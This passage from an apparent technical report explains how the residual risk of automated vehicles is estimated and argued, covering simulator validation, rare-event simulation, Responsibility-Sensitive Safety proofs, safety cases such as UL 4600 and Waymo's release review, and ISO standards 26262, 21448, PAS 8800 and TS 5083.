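| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 1% | 63% |
| 1 in 2 | 1 in 1,000 | 99% | 10% |

The second fault would cause 500 times as many failures in service as the first, yet the category tests would probably miss it.

When developers test in a simulator, they must also show that its results are accurate. Zhao and colleagues propose a statistical check. In their example, a car has 17 near-misses in 500 real encounters (3.4 per cent) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25 per cent). The developers want to be 95 per cent confident that the two estimates differ by no more than two percentage points. They can be only 83 per cent confident, or 91 per cent after doubling the number of simulated encounters. They then improve the simulator, which now produces 58 near-misses in 2,000 encounters (2.9 per cent), and their confidence reaches the required 95 per cent.

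The developers run 50,000 encounters in the approved simulator and find a near-miss rate of 2.83 per cent, give or take 0.15 points. That margin applies only to the simulated rate. The check allowed the simulated and real estimates to differ by up to two points, so the real rate could still be much higher or lower.

Rare failures are harder to check, as Zhao and colleagues warn. If one encounter in 18,000 causes a severe injury, as in BMW's blocked lane, then 500 real encounters have a 97 per cent chance of containing none. The real results would then match those of a simulator that never produces a severe injury. Developers would therefore need other evidence, such as the quality of the simulator's physical models. BMW's method avoids part of the problem because it measures real sensors on a track and simulates mainly the braking and the collision, whose physics is simpler.

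### Reaching rare crashes faster

Even with a perfect simulator, estimating the probability of a rare crash can take a long time. Developers need about 100 simulated crashes to estimate it with a relative standard error of 10 per cent. If the car crashes in one of every two million encounters, that means about 200 million runs. Rare-event simulation reduces the number by devoting more of the computing time to dangerous situations.

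One such method, importance sampling, draws dangerous conditions more often than they occur in reality and corrects for this afterwards. Suppose that a car crashes only when an obstacle appears less than 20 metres ahead, which happens in one encounter in 10,000. The developers simulate only these encounters and find a crash in one of every 200. Multiplying the two rates gives one crash per two million encounters, and 20,000 runs are enough for a standard error of 10 per cent. But if the car also crashes in a condition that the developers excluded, their estimate will be too low and the results will not reveal the error.

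Splitting requires less advance knowledge of where the danger lies. The program detects runs that come close to a crash, copies them and continues each copy with different random events. For example, one run in 100 may come within 10 metres of the obstacle, one in 100 of its copies within 3 metres, and one in 200 of the next copies may crash. Multiplying these probabilities again gives one in two million, but no single stage has to produce an event rarer than one in 200. Subset simulation similarly breaks a rare event into a chain of less rare ones.

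These methods reduce only one source of error. He, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems*, show that developers can claim a bound on the real risk if

simulated risk + sampling error + error from the simulated vehicle + error from the simulated surroundings < claimed bound

Rare-event methods reduce the sampling error, but the other two errors stay the same however many simulations developers run. At a target of 10⁻⁷, even a small error of either kind can exceed the simulated risk. He et al. consider the error from the surroundings hard to calculate because traffic has so many variables with irregular distributions.

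Betschinske and colleagues compared ways of reducing the amount of road testing needed to quantify residual risk. They found that every one had missing steps or other substantial shortcomings, and that none could replace road testing completely.

### What a proof guarantees

A mathematical proof can cover infinitely many situations without simulating any of them. The best-known example for driving is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules that Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua published in 2017. Werling and colleagues cite it for the safe distance that each of BMW's sensor channels checks.

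The rule for following another car shows how such a proof works. The follower drives at speed v, reacts after a time T and can brake at a rate of at least b. The car ahead drives at speed u and can brake at a rate of at most c, which is no less than b. Leaving aside that the follower might still be accelerating while it reacts, the safe distance is

vT + v²/(2b) − u²/(2c)

The first two terms are the distance the follower travels before it stops, and the last is the shortest distance in which the car ahead can stop. If the gap is larger than the difference, the follower cannot hit the car ahead by braking too late, no matter why the driver in front brakes. At 60 km/h, with a reaction time of half a second, b = 7 m/s² and c = 8 m/s², the safe distance is about 11 metres.

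The guarantee no longer holds if an assumption is wrong. If worn tyres limit the follower's braking to 5 m/s², it needs a gap of about 19 metres and may crash if it keeps only 11. The proof also assumes that the follower knows the other car's position and speed, which it gets from imperfect sensors. More cautious assumptions are less likely to be violated, but they require larger gaps, and a car that always assumed the worst could hardly move in dense traffic.

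Responsibility-Sensitive Safety is meant to ensure that an automated car does not cause a collision. But a car that keeps a perfect distance can still be hit from behind, and much of Waymo's remaining injury risk seems to come from such crashes, which a proof that the car will not cause a collision would not rule out.

Proving that a complete vehicle is safe in every possible scenario is far more difficult. He and colleagues explain that the computing time can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. Simplified models make the calculation easier, but they have to be conservative, so they treat many safe situations as dangerous. He and colleagues propose that engineers prove the vehicle is safe in situations where this is feasible and use statistics to bound the risk in all others. They present this as a roadmap, with several of the necessary methods still to be developed.

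A proof of driving rules can help bound residual risk. If the proof is correct and the software follows the rules, the car can cause a collision of the type the rules cover only when at least one assumption fails. Such collisions therefore cannot be more frequent than failed assumptions, which engineers may be able to count on the road. For example, 30,000 hours without a failed assumption would show, with 95 per cent confidence, that failures happen less than once in 10,000 hours. To show that deaths happen no more than once in ten million hours, the engineers would also have to show that no more than one failed assumption in a thousand kills someone. That would again require knowing how often the sensors and brakes fail, and whether they fail together.

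## What does a safety case show?

Road tests, crash records, calculations and proofs each cover part of a vehicle's residual risk. A developer combines them in an argument called a safety case. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, "that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment". *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) traces the idea to the 1970s, when engineers began to require an argument explaining how a system's design and tests together ensure its safety.

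### One claim and its support

A claim is a statement about the vehicle or its surroundings that can be true or false. Evidence is a record of something observed, such as a test report. The argument is the reasoning by which the evidence, or a set of smaller claims, justifies the larger claim. An assumption is anything else that must be true for the argument to hold, and it needs its own evidence.

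Here is an invented fragment about pedestrians at unmarked crossings:

- Claim: within its ODD, the vehicle fails to yield to at most one in 10,000 pedestrians at unmarked crossings.
- Subclaim on detection: it detects the pedestrian too late in at most one of 20,000 encounters. Evidence: 60,000 logged encounters without a late detection.
- Subclaim on response: after detecting a pedestrian in time, it fails to yield in at most one of 20,000 encounters. Evidence: 60,000 simulated encounters without such a failure.
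- Assumption on the data: both sets of encounters are representative of the ODD. Evidence: a comparison with data from the fleet.
- Assumption on completeness: the vehicle cannot fail to yield in any other way. Evidence: a hazard analysis.
- Argument: the two failure rates add up to one in 10,000. The tests support each rate with 95 per cent confidence, so the developers can be at least 90 per cent confident that both hold, provided that the assumptions are true.

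A defeater is a fact that would overturn part of a safety case. If the fleet fails to yield 12 times in its next 20,000 encounters, the claim is almost certainly false, because a vehicle that satisfied it would fail about twice. Bloomfield and Rushby call this a rebutting defeater. An undercutting defeater removes the reason to believe the claim but leaves open whether it is true. For example, a reviewer may discover that all 60,000 logged encounters happened in daylight, although the ODD includes night. The completeness assumption could also fail, perhaps because a remote worker can tell a waiting vehicle to drive on.

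Residual risk can appear in a safety case as a number. Suppose the case claims that the vehicle fails in at most one of every 10,000 encounters with a pedestrian at an unmarked crossing. If it has two such encounters an hour, and one failure in 1,000 injures someone, the residual risk is at most 2 × 10⁻⁷ injuries per hour. Residual risk can also appear as a judgement. No test gives a probability that the hazard analysis is complete, so reviewers have to decide whether it is thorough enough. Developers may also know of a gap, such as a shortage of wheelchair users in the logs, and record it as a doubt that they accept.

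### What UL 4600 requires

UL 4600 is a voluntary standard. According to UL's *Intent and key principles*, it prescribes the topics a developer has to address in a safety case, but not a design process. *Achieving the Safety and Security of the End-to-End AV Pipeline* (2024) points out that it also sets no pass/fail criteria for safety. For perception, for example, the draft on which the standard's committee voted requires developers to support their claim of acceptable performance by reporting at least how often the system misses objects and how often it detects objects that do not exist, but it lets them choose the tests (*A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving*, 2021).

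Developers also choose what "safe" means. UL 4600 defines it as having acceptable risk after mitigation, "as defined by the *safety case*". Koopman and Widen explain that whoever creates the case must define safety and then argue that the vehicle achieves it. The standard highly recommends adding up the total risk but does not require it. So one developer could aim for half the human death rate and another for a tenth of it, and both could conform to the standard.

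ANSI/UL 4600 requires an independent assessor to check the safety case, but the assessor may work for the developer. Koopman, a principal contributor to the standard, writes in his unofficial *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* (2021) that the assessor mainly audits whether the case is complete and traceable. In a self-assessment, experts on the development team do the substantive technical review. The assessment report covers how far the developer conforms to the standard, not what the case contains. Developers must also monitor safety performance indicators, which *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) describes as a means of keeping the case valid.

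### How Waymo builds its case

Waymo has published its method for building a safety case but not the case itself. Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues (2023), in *Building a Credible Case for Safety*, call their account "a methods paper, not a results paper". The top claim in Waymo's case is the absence of unreasonable risk, and the company divides the hazards that threaten it into three layers:

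- Architectural hazards come from choices built into the vehicle. For example, the placement of the sensors may leave a blind spot.
- Behavioural hazards come from the way the vehicle drives, such as passing too close to a cyclist.
- In-service operational hazards come from running the service. For example, an intruder may get into a car.

For behavioural hazards, Waymo records what each of its test methods covers, including how severe the harm could be, whether the vehicle starts a conflict or responds to one, and whether the vehicle is working normally or with a fault. It also distinguishes obeying traffic law from avoiding conflicts and avoiding collisions, and separates judgements about single events from averages. This makes gaps easier to find. For instance, Waymo's collision avoidance tests cover only conflicts that other road users start while the vehicle is working normally. Other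 methods have to cover conflicts that the vehicle starts and driving with a failed sensor.

Every method in the case has to support the same two subclaims: that its acceptance criterion is reasonable, and that credible evidence shows the vehicle meets it. In the collision avoidance tests, Waymo compares its software with a model of an unimpaired human driver whose eyes are on the conflict, so it has to justify that benchmark to support the first subclaim. To support the second, Waymo has to show that the method is rigorous, that staff apply it consistently and that the tests cover enough of the relevant situations. The company also assesses whether all the criteria together are sufficient and whether its staff work as the case describes.

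The case consists of tables written in ordinary language. Each argument appears with its evidence, a column of limitations, and a column giving the alternatives Waymo rejected and why.

A later paper, *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025), explains how this case relates to new software. The case is an argument that Waymo's principles, test methods and decision procedures are justified, and that applying them consistently will keep its releases free of unreasonable risk. Waymo then decides on each release in a separate review. This suits a company that updates its software often, but the case alone does not establish the risk of any particular release.

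### How Waymo approves a release

The release review uses twelve criteria. The last column of the table shows whether each relies mainly on figures or on judgement.

| Criterion | What Waymo checks | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| System safety | Have analysts examined the hazards, and have engineers reduced those above the risk target? | Progress figures and judgement |
| Cybersecurity | How feasible is an attack, and how much harm could it do? | Judgement |
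| Verification and validation | Does the system pass the checks attached to each requirement, and how risky are any failures? | Test results and judgement |
| Collision avoidance testing | Does it do well enough against the model driver in each group of scenarios? | Figures |
| Predicted collision risk | How do its predicted collision rates, by severity, compare with human rates? | Figures |
| Impeded progress | How often does it stop improperly, get stranded or delay others? | Figures |
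| Rules of the road | Does it reach the minimum scores and target rates for obeying traffic law? | Figures, with a review of selected events |
| Vulnerable road users | How does it behave near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists? | Judgement informed by figures |
| High-severity assessment | Do the tests cover situations that could cause serious injuries, and how does it perform in them? | Both |
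| Conservative severity estimates | Has someone dealt with every relevant bug, assuming the worst plausible harm? | Judgement, with completion figures |
| Risk management | Has the company reviewed every risk above "very low" and met its deadlines? | Judgement, with counts of open issues |
| Field safety | Can staff detect new dangers on the road and suspend the service if necessary? | Judgement |

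Predicted collision risk is the criterion closest to an estimate of residual risk. Analysts combine data on collisions and near-collisions from testing and earlier operation with simulations of how events could have turned out. They compare the predicted rates with those of human drivers and earlier releases, and assess their confidence in the difference. But the criterion covers only the vehicle's driving behaviour, so it would leave out an injury caused by a hacker.

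The criterion for impeded progress covers some of the harm that crash statistics omit, such as a robotaxi blocking a road.

Three groups inside Waymo take part in the decision. Each method has an owner, who recommends targets for the Safety Board to approve before the evaluation. The owner then reports on how the release performed. A steering committee of senior leaders reviews the reports and drafts a recommendation, and the Safety Board makes the final decision on the release. No criterion automatically outranks the others, although single events have blocked or restricted deployments.

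The board also decides how Waymo introduces the release. It can exclude denser fog from the ODD, update the fleet in stages, limit the total mileage or allow fewer miles in a less familiar city. A mileage limit reduces the harm a bad release can do before anyone notices. By Waymo's benchmark, human drivers have about 0.2 serious-injury crashes per million miles. With a limit of 500,000 miles, a release as dangerous as human drivers would cause about 0.1 such crashes on average, and a release ten times as dangerous would cause about one. The limit bounds the expected harm only for an assumed worst-case crash rate, which someone still has to justify.

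Favarò and colleagues write that a full quantitative sum of risks from such different sources is "not currently achievable". The board instead relies on a "qualitative aggregation" of the results. BMW calculated a total, but only for a system confined to motorway traffic jams, and the total left out programming errors.

Waymo did not include its targets in the paper. Favarò and colleagues argue that industry and regulators should agree on minimum benchmarks, but only after settling which metrics to use. Until then, an outsider who reads the twelve criteria can learn what Waymo measures but not how good a result has to be.

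### Templates for the argument

The University of York's *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) gives developers more help with writing the argument itself. It provides diagrams that developers fill in for a particular system. The top claim is that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life. Developers support this claim with one argument about operation inside the intended conditions and another about what happens outside them.

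SACE has eight stages. Developers define the operating context, identify hazardous scenarios, specify safe behaviour and derive requirements from it. They then justify the design, deal with failures the design might introduce, plan for operation outside the intended conditions and verify the result. If they find problems at a later stage, they may have to return to an earlier one.

A hazardous scenario in SACE combines a situation, the state of the surroundings and a decision by the system. At the unmarked crossing, for example, a pedestrian might approach while a parked van hides them, and the vehicle might decide to keep its speed. The level of detail matters because a list that includes only "people" omits differences between adults and children that affect safety. Similarly, an office robot's lidar may fail to detect a translucent door.

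At critical points, the templates require developers to justify their confidence in a separate argument, for example by explaining why they think they have found enough hazardous scenarios. Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can list every scenario on an urban street. Expert reviews and field data can reduce the number of missing scenarios, but the developers still have to judge when the list is good enough. SACE also assumes that an acceptable definition of "sufficiently safe" already exists, and it covers only the work before release.

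### Making doubts explicit

Bloomfield and Rushby's proposed framework, Assurance 2.0, has stricter rules of reasoning. As far as possible, every step should be deductive, so that if the smaller claims are true, the larger one must be too. Developers who argue that a vehicle is safe because they have controlled every hazard on a list must also show that the list is complete. If they cannot yet show this, they mark the gap with a placeholder. For a car on open roads, the problem of missing scenarios discussed earlier then appears in the case as an unsupported claim that reviewers can see.

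Assurance 2.0 also tests whether evidence can distinguish a claim from its opposite. One measure compares the probability of seeing evidence e if claim c is true with the probability of seeing it if c is false:

[P(e | c) − P(e | not c)] / [P(e | c) + P(e | not c)]

A result near 1 means the evidence is strong, and a result near 0 means it is almost useless. Suppose a camera misses either one pedestrian in 100,000, as its developers claim, or one in 10,000. The chance of no misses in 1,000 encounters is 99 per cent in the first case and 90 per cent in the second, so the measure is only 0.04. For 60,000 encounters with no misses, it is 0.99. Bloomfield and Rushby usually recommend rough grades such as "low" and "high" instead of numbers, but the comparison still shows when a test that sounds impressive would probably have gone well even if the claim were false.

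Developers then search for defeaters and must refute each one, change the system or the argument, or accept it as a residual doubt. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) summarises the kinds of residual doubt in the framework, which include doubts about the reasoning, the evidence and conditions outside developers' control, such as pedestrians growing bolder.

Bloomfield and Rushby call a case indefeasible if its authors have dealt with all the doubts they identified and no credible doubt remains that would change the conclusion. Known doubts may remain if someone has examined and consciously accepted them. Doubts that nobody has thought of are a bigger problem, because they can make a case defeasible without anyone noticing. On an open road there may always be such doubts, so a developer can show that it searched for them thoroughly but not that it found them all.

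In *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025) try to make the search more systematic. They work at the University of Warwick and Wayve, a British developer of end-to-end driving software. They divide development into requirements, testing and the period after release, then look for claims and doubts under six headings borrowed from factory quality control: people, machines, methods, materials, measurement and environment. This grid makes a team less likely to forget a whole topic, but the team can fill in every box and still overlook a hazard.

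### Objections and replies

A developer can write a safety case to satisfy an auditor rather than to find problems. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) warns that a case treated as a paperwork exercise is likely to be written after the fact and become "shelf-ware". The best-known example is the safety case for the British military aircraft Nimrod XV230, which caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people who prepared the case had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, because it had flown successfully for decades.

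Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who defend safety cases, reply that developers don't always produce them at the end. But *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* reports that "wrapping up" at the end of development is widespread in the car industry, and cites a warning that engineers who collect evidence first tend to build the argument around whatever they have. A team that writes the crossing argument early will notice that it needs data from night driving while there is still time to collect it, rather than a week before release, when the team will be tempted to argue that darkness makes little difference.

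Confirmation bias is a harder objection to dismiss, and Habli and colleagues accept it as credible. Leveson argues that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. Waymo responds with its columns for limitations and counter-arguments. It also assigns the writing to safety experts who did not develop or run the methods the case describes, and another internal reviewer checks it for bias. These people are independent of the test methods, but they all work for a company that wants to release its product.

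Bloomfield and Rushby suggest asking a different team to write a countercase, which argues that the system is unsafe. That team needs only one strong defeater to succeed. A team that lists defeaters to its own case could still dismiss twenty easy doubts and leave out the difficult one. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns of such "confidence-inflating" defeaters and recommends that authors record their reasons for including or dismissing each doubt, so that reviewers can check them. There is little evidence yet on how well these measures work. Bloomfield and Rushby had not yet evaluated countercases in 2020, and Chen and colleagues list confirmation bias and the practical handling of defeaters among the framework's remaining limitations.

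There is also no agreed way to combine confidence in many claims into confidence in the whole case. If all the steps are deductive and the claims are independent, Bloomfield and Rushby multiply the confidence in each. Twenty claims with 95 per cent confidence each give only 36 per cent confidence in the top claim. If the claims may depend on one another, adding up the doubts is safer. In the crossing example, the two test results contribute 5 percentage points of doubt each. If reviewers also have a 10 per cent doubt about each assumption, the guaranteed confidence in the claim falls from 90 to 70 per cent.

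In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway examined twelve more elaborate proposals. They varied the proposers' own examples and found that every proposal could give implausible results. They write that they know of little evidence that practitioners would get trustworthy results from any proposed technique. Proponents usually offer an example with a plausible answer instead of an experiment or a historical study.

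Rushby's slides, *CLARISSA Confidence Measures*, respond by limiting how assessors use the numbers. Assessors calculate them only after judging the argument sound, and use them to find weak parts and compare arguments. They still get a figure for the doubt about the top claim, normally the sum of the doubts about all the evidence, but they use judgement, not this figure, to decide whether to accept the case.

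All of these problems are harder for outsiders to detect when developers keep their safety cases secret, and UL 4600 does not require developers to publish them. Waymo says that publishing its methods invites criticism and reduces concern that it reports only favourable results. Aurora, which develops driverless lorries, has also published a framework for its safety case. Outsiders can use a published method to criticise the questions a company asks, but they need access to the evidence to look for undercutting defeaters, which are reasons to doubt that the evidence supports the claim.

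It is unclear whether safety cases make systems safer. *Ethical Assurance* (2021) describes the evidence as inconclusive and cites two reasons from the researchers Sujan and Habli. Companies mostly use safety cases where accidents are severe but rare, which leaves little data, and preparation methods vary widely between industries. Habli and colleagues answer that nobody has established the effectiveness of most other safety activities either. This is a fair reason not to single out safety cases, but it isn't evidence that they work. Robotaxis have enough minor crashes for a comparison between companies, but only Waymo publishes enough data to calculate a crash rate.

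### A bound or a decision?

A safety case can include a bound on residual risk, but the bound has to come from the evidence. The crossing example includes one because the developers collected 60,000 clean encounters of each kind. With only 60 of each, no argument could have justified the same bound. A good case makes the conditions of a bound easier to challenge. For example, Kalra and Paddock's calculation assumes that test miles resemble future driving, and in a safety case that assumption would be a separate claim with its own evidence.

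The case could also help to justify the starting confidence that conservative Bayesian inference requires. Bloomfield and Rushby propose using confidence that the system has no faults as that starting point. Zhao and colleagues' assessor needed 90 per cent starting confidence to accept 69 million clean miles as enough. If that confidence depended on 20 independent claims, the assessor would need about 99.5 per cent confidence in each. Few assessors could distinguish 99.5 per cent from 97 per cent by judgement, but 97 per cent confidence in each claim would give only 54 per cent overall.

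To bound the risk of the whole vehicle, developers would have to bound the contribution of every hazard, including those they have not identified. UL 4600 and SACE do not require this, and Waymo's release review does not produce a single figure for total risk. Such safety cases may include good bounds on particular risks, such as collisions of a certain severity, but they justify a decision to accept a total risk that nobody has bounded. Reviewers with access to the case can check whether that decision was reasonable, given what the developers knew and which doubts they accepted.

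## What does conformity with a standard show?

Reviewers of a safety case have to judge whether an argument made for one vehicle is convincing. Conformity with a standard is easier to check, because the standard lists in advance the analyses, tests and records that developers have to produce. Four documents from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) matter most for driverless cars. ISO 26262 covers faults in electronics and software, ISO 21448 covers systems that work as designed but not well enough, ISO/PAS 8800 covers components that use AI, and ISO/TS 5083 covers automated driving as a whole. The developer or an assessor declares conformity, because ISO does not certify products.

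### ISO 26262: from a hazard to an integrity level

Analysts who follow ISO 26262 pair a driving situation with a malfunction, such as a failure to brake for a stationary car, and rate the pair on three scales:

- Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (fatal injuries, or injuries that the victim may not survive).
- Exposure runs from E0 (so unlikely that analysts may ignore it) to E4 (the situation arises on almost every drive).
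- Controllability runs from C0 (generally controllable) to C3 (more than one in ten drivers would fail to prevent the harm).

A table converts the ratings into an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A to D, with D the strictest. If no rating is zero, adding the three numbers gives the same result: 10 means ASIL D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. For anything lower, ordinary quality management is enough.

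Werling and colleagues rate the partially blocked lane from BMW's risk calculation, in which the car ahead steers around a stopped vehicle. The severity is S3, because one in ten collisions would kill someone. The exposure is E2, because the car encounters the situation once in 50 hours, or at most eight times in a year of 400 driving hours. The controllability is C3, because the driver is not watching the road and the stopped vehicle will not move. The three numbers add up to 8, so the hazard gets ASIL B.

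The level determines how thoroughly engineers have to work. For the software that decides whether to brake, ASIL B requires an automated search of the code for errors, and tests that run every statement and every branch. The developers do not have to calculate how often the hardware will fail at random, because ISO 26262 requires that only at higher levels.

An integrity level and a failure rate can suggest very different degrees of danger for the same hazard. BMW's analysts allowed the car to fail in at most one of two million such encounters, or once in 100 million hours. In IEC 61508, the general industrial standard from which ISO 26262 derives, that rate lies on the border between the two strictest of four levels, but ISO 26262 puts the hazard in its second-lowest level. The levels differ partly because BMW derived its limit from human driving in traffic jams, where few people die. Werling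 and colleagues point out that the ISO table implies the same acceptable risk everywhere, so its levels can be too lenient where human drivers are already very safe.

The rating also depends on how much the vehicle drives in a year. A robotaxi that drove 4,000 hours would encounter the blocked lane about 80 times instead of eight. Its exposure would rise to E3 and its integrity level to C, although the risk per hour would be the same.

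### The target behind the tables

ISO 26262 does not state how much total risk is acceptable, but Werling and colleagues reconstruct the order of magnitude from its tables. For an ASIL D hazard, random hardware failures may cause the dangerous behaviour at most about 10⁻⁸ times per hour, or once in 100 million hours. They compare this with a criterion called minimum endogenous mortality, which starts from the death rate of the healthiest age group, about 2 × 10⁻⁴ per person per year. A new technology may add a twentieth of that rate. For someone who spends 400 hours a year in the vehicle, this gives

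(2 × 10⁻⁴ / 20) / 400 hours = 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour

The hardware target covers only random failures of parts such as chips, and it applies to each hazard separately. A vehicle with 50 ASIL D hazards could meet every target and still have a dangerous hardware failure once in two million hours. Programming errors and failures to detect pedestrians would cause further dangerous behavior. An ASIL D rating on a component is therefore not a guarantee that it will behave dangerously less than once in 100 million hours.

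### Correct work on an incomplete specification

ISO 26262 takes the vehicle's specified behaviour as given and deals only with deviations from it. Werling and colleagues illustrate this with potholes. If the specification requires the car to slow down on bad roads, then failing to slow down is a malfunction that the developers have to analyse. Without that requirement, a car that hits a pothole at full speed is working as specified, and the developers could do everything ISO 26262 requires without ever considering the problem.

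The standard's first edition did not have to cover whether the intended behaviour was itself safe, since a human driver was there to notice the pothole. ISO is now preparing a new edition and opened a 12-week ballot on several draft parts on 14 October 2026. One of these drafts, *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8*, still excludes from its scope "nominal performance", which is how well a system works when nothing in it is broken.

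ISO 26262 also makes little allowance for the safety gained by combining imperfect components. Developers may implement an ASIL D requirement with two ASIL B components only if they are sufficiently independent and each fulfils the requirement by itself. Each of BMW's camera, radar and lidar channels occasionally misses an obstacle, so none fulfils the requirement alone. BMW therefore had to develop each channel to the same integrity level as the whole function, even though the car brakes if any two detect the obstacle.

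### ISO 21448: known and unknown scenarios

*Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO 21448, 2022) covers hazards caused by an incomplete specification or by a working component that does not perform well enough, which ISO 26262 leaves out. It sorts scenarios into four areas.

| | Known to the developers | Unknown to the developers |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | A pedestrian crosses in daylight, and tests show that the car stops | A horse-drawn cart turns across the road, which nobody has tested but the car would handle |
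| Hazardous | Low sun blinds the camera, and the developers have not yet solved the problem | The car mistakes a reflection in a shop window for an empty lane, and nobody has noticed |

Developers address the known hazardous scenarios by changing the vehicle or restricting where it may drive. They use test driving, simulation and field data to discover the unknown ones. Before release, they must evaluate the residual risk from both kinds.

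Betschinske and colleagues explain in their summary of ISO 21448 that its recommended methods for unknown hazards include long fleet tests. These tests count dangerous events, so they do not require a complete list of scenarios.

Developers first choose an acceptance criterion for the residual risk, such as a comparison with human drivers or minimum endogenous mortality. They then set a validation target, which is the result that a test has to produce to show that the vehicle meets the criterion. If the test is a drive without a single dangerous event, the target is a distance:

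distance = −ln(α) / A

Here A is the highest acceptable rate of dangerous events per kilometre, and α is the chance that a system exactly at that rate will pass the test. Kalra and Paddock's figure of 275 million miles comes from this formula with α set at 5 per cent.

ISO's worked example is automatic emergency braking, which may brake for no reason and cause a rear-end collision. In the example, unintended braking must be no more frequent than the rear-end collisions that human drivers cause. If human drivers cause one every two million kilometres, the developers would need to drive six million kilometres without unintended braking to be 95 per cent confident that the system meets this limit. If they can show that only one in ten cases of unintended braking would lead to a collision, they may allow ten times as many, and 600,000 kilometres are enough.

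ISO 21448 sets no minimum confidence level. Betschinske and colleagues put the level in ISO's example at 67 per cent, which would give a system at the limit of acceptability a one-in-three chance of passing. Testing to 99 per cent confidence would take about four times as long. They report a factor of 4.6, which is consistent with an original level of 63 per cent. Two developers could therefore both conform to ISO 21448 with the same acceptance criterion, even if one had much weaker evidence of meeting it.

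### When nobody is watching the road

This kind of test is practical for driver assistance. Werling and colleagues describe a lane-keeping assistant with a simple limiter, developed to ASIL D, that prevents the steering from jerking the car out of its lane. The assistant may still let the car drift, but the driver can usually correct that, so one failure in 1,000 hours may be acceptable. About 3,000 hours without a failure would show with 95 per cent confidence that failures are no more frequent than that. Ten cars driving eight hours a day could complete those hours in less than six weeks.

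At level 3 and above, nobody is watching the road and ready to correct a sudden mistake, so a failure is much more likely to end in a crash. The acceptable rate of failures therefore falls towards the acceptable rate of harm. To show that they meet the EU's indicative criterion of one death in ten million hours, the developers would need about 30 million hours of driving without a death, which would take the same ten cars about 1,000 years.

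Betschinske and colleagues warn that developers also cannot make up for a failed test by driving further, because every extension gives a bad system another chance to pass. Suppose that a company plans to drive 275 million miles without a death, but after one death extends the test to 435 million miles, the distance required if the test had allowed one death from the start. A car as dangerous as human drivers would then have a chance of about 7.6 per cent of passing, instead of 5 per cent. To keep the promised confidence, the company has to set its stopping rule before the test starts.

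A draft of ISO/TS 5083 suggested that a level 3 system should have about as much real-world test driving as a modern level 2 system. That much driving is affordable, but it cannot establish a very low bound on risk by itself. If the test lasted 100,000 hours without a dangerous failure, it would show only that such failures happen fewer than three times per 100,000 hours. That limit is 300 times the EU's rate for deaths, so the developers would need other evidence that very few of these failures kill anyone. ISO 21448 suggests dividing the vehicle's acceptable risk into targets for its components, but Werling and colleagues find it vague about how to do this.

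### Learned components and complete systems

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), adapts the two older standards to machine learning. A PAS, or "publicly available specification", needs less agreement among ISO's members than a full standard. According to Chen and colleagues, the work ISO/PAS 8800 prescribes includes identifying the hazards of a learned component, checking the quality and coverage of its training and test data, and monitoring its behaviour in use.

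If a perception network may miss at most one pedestrian in 10,000, ISO/PAS 8800 can help its developers plan the data and tests to meet that target. But Werling and colleagues point out that somebody must first derive the target from the acceptable risk of the whole vehicle, using ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. Those standards do not explain how to do this for a level 3 system. ISO/PAS 8800 also recommends the same methods at every integrity level, from ASIL A to ASIL D.

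The newest of the four, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (2025), or ISO/TS 5083, covers level 3 and level 4 systems from design to operation. It brings the other documents together under a safety case. Its clause on defining risk acceptance criteria includes a quantitative criterion as an example solution, so an outsider cannot learn from a declaration of conformity alone how much risk the developer accepted. ISO/TS 5083 exempts any system that was in operation or under development before its publication in April 2025, including BMW's level 3 system and the robotaxis Waymo already had on the road.

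ISO plans to revise all four documents. It marked ISO/TS 5083 for revision in December 2025, eight months after publication. In July 2026 it began studying a working draft for a second edition of ISO 21448. In October it registered *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* as a new project, the first part of a planned series of full standards on the subject of ISO/PAS 8800. The published editions apply in the meantime. Revision is sensible in a young field, but it means few automated vehicles will build up a long record under any one edition.

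### From finished work to low risk

A declaration of conformity means that the developers did the prescribed work, or at least that an assessor was satisfied that they did. To conclude from this that the vehicle's residual risk is low, one needs two more premises:

1. Earlier systems whose developers did this work have rarely failed dangerously.
2. The new system is similar enough to those earlier systems for their record to apply.

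Werling and colleagues rely on these premises for BMW's software. They write that software safety depends on methods that past projects have validated and that, in their experience, make errors rare enough for the integrity level in question.

Conventional car electronics have been used for a very large number of hours. If 50 million cars have a certain type of brake controller and each drives 400 hours a year, the controllers run for 20 billion hours a year. A failure that happened once in a billion hours would occur about 20 times a year, often enough for the manufacturer to have a good chance of noticing it. A good record does not prove that ISO 26262 made the controllers reliable, because careful companies might have built good ones without it. But a new controller that resembles the old ones and comes from the same process will probably be reliable too.

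That record also depends partly on human drivers. If drivers correct 99 of every 100 unwanted steering movements, only one failure in a hundred appears in the crash statistics. The same software in a driverless car could cause many more crashes without failing more often.

Under ISO 26262's "proven in use" argument, developers may rely on an existing component's field record instead of repeating some of the prescribed work. The 2018 edition requires 1.2 billion hours without a dangerous incident for ASIL D and 12 million for ASIL A, the lowest integrity level. Waymo's 271.3 million driverless miles, the largest published record of driverless cars, correspond to about 11 million hours at 25 miles per hour. That is less than the ASIL A requirement, and the record covers many versions of the software.

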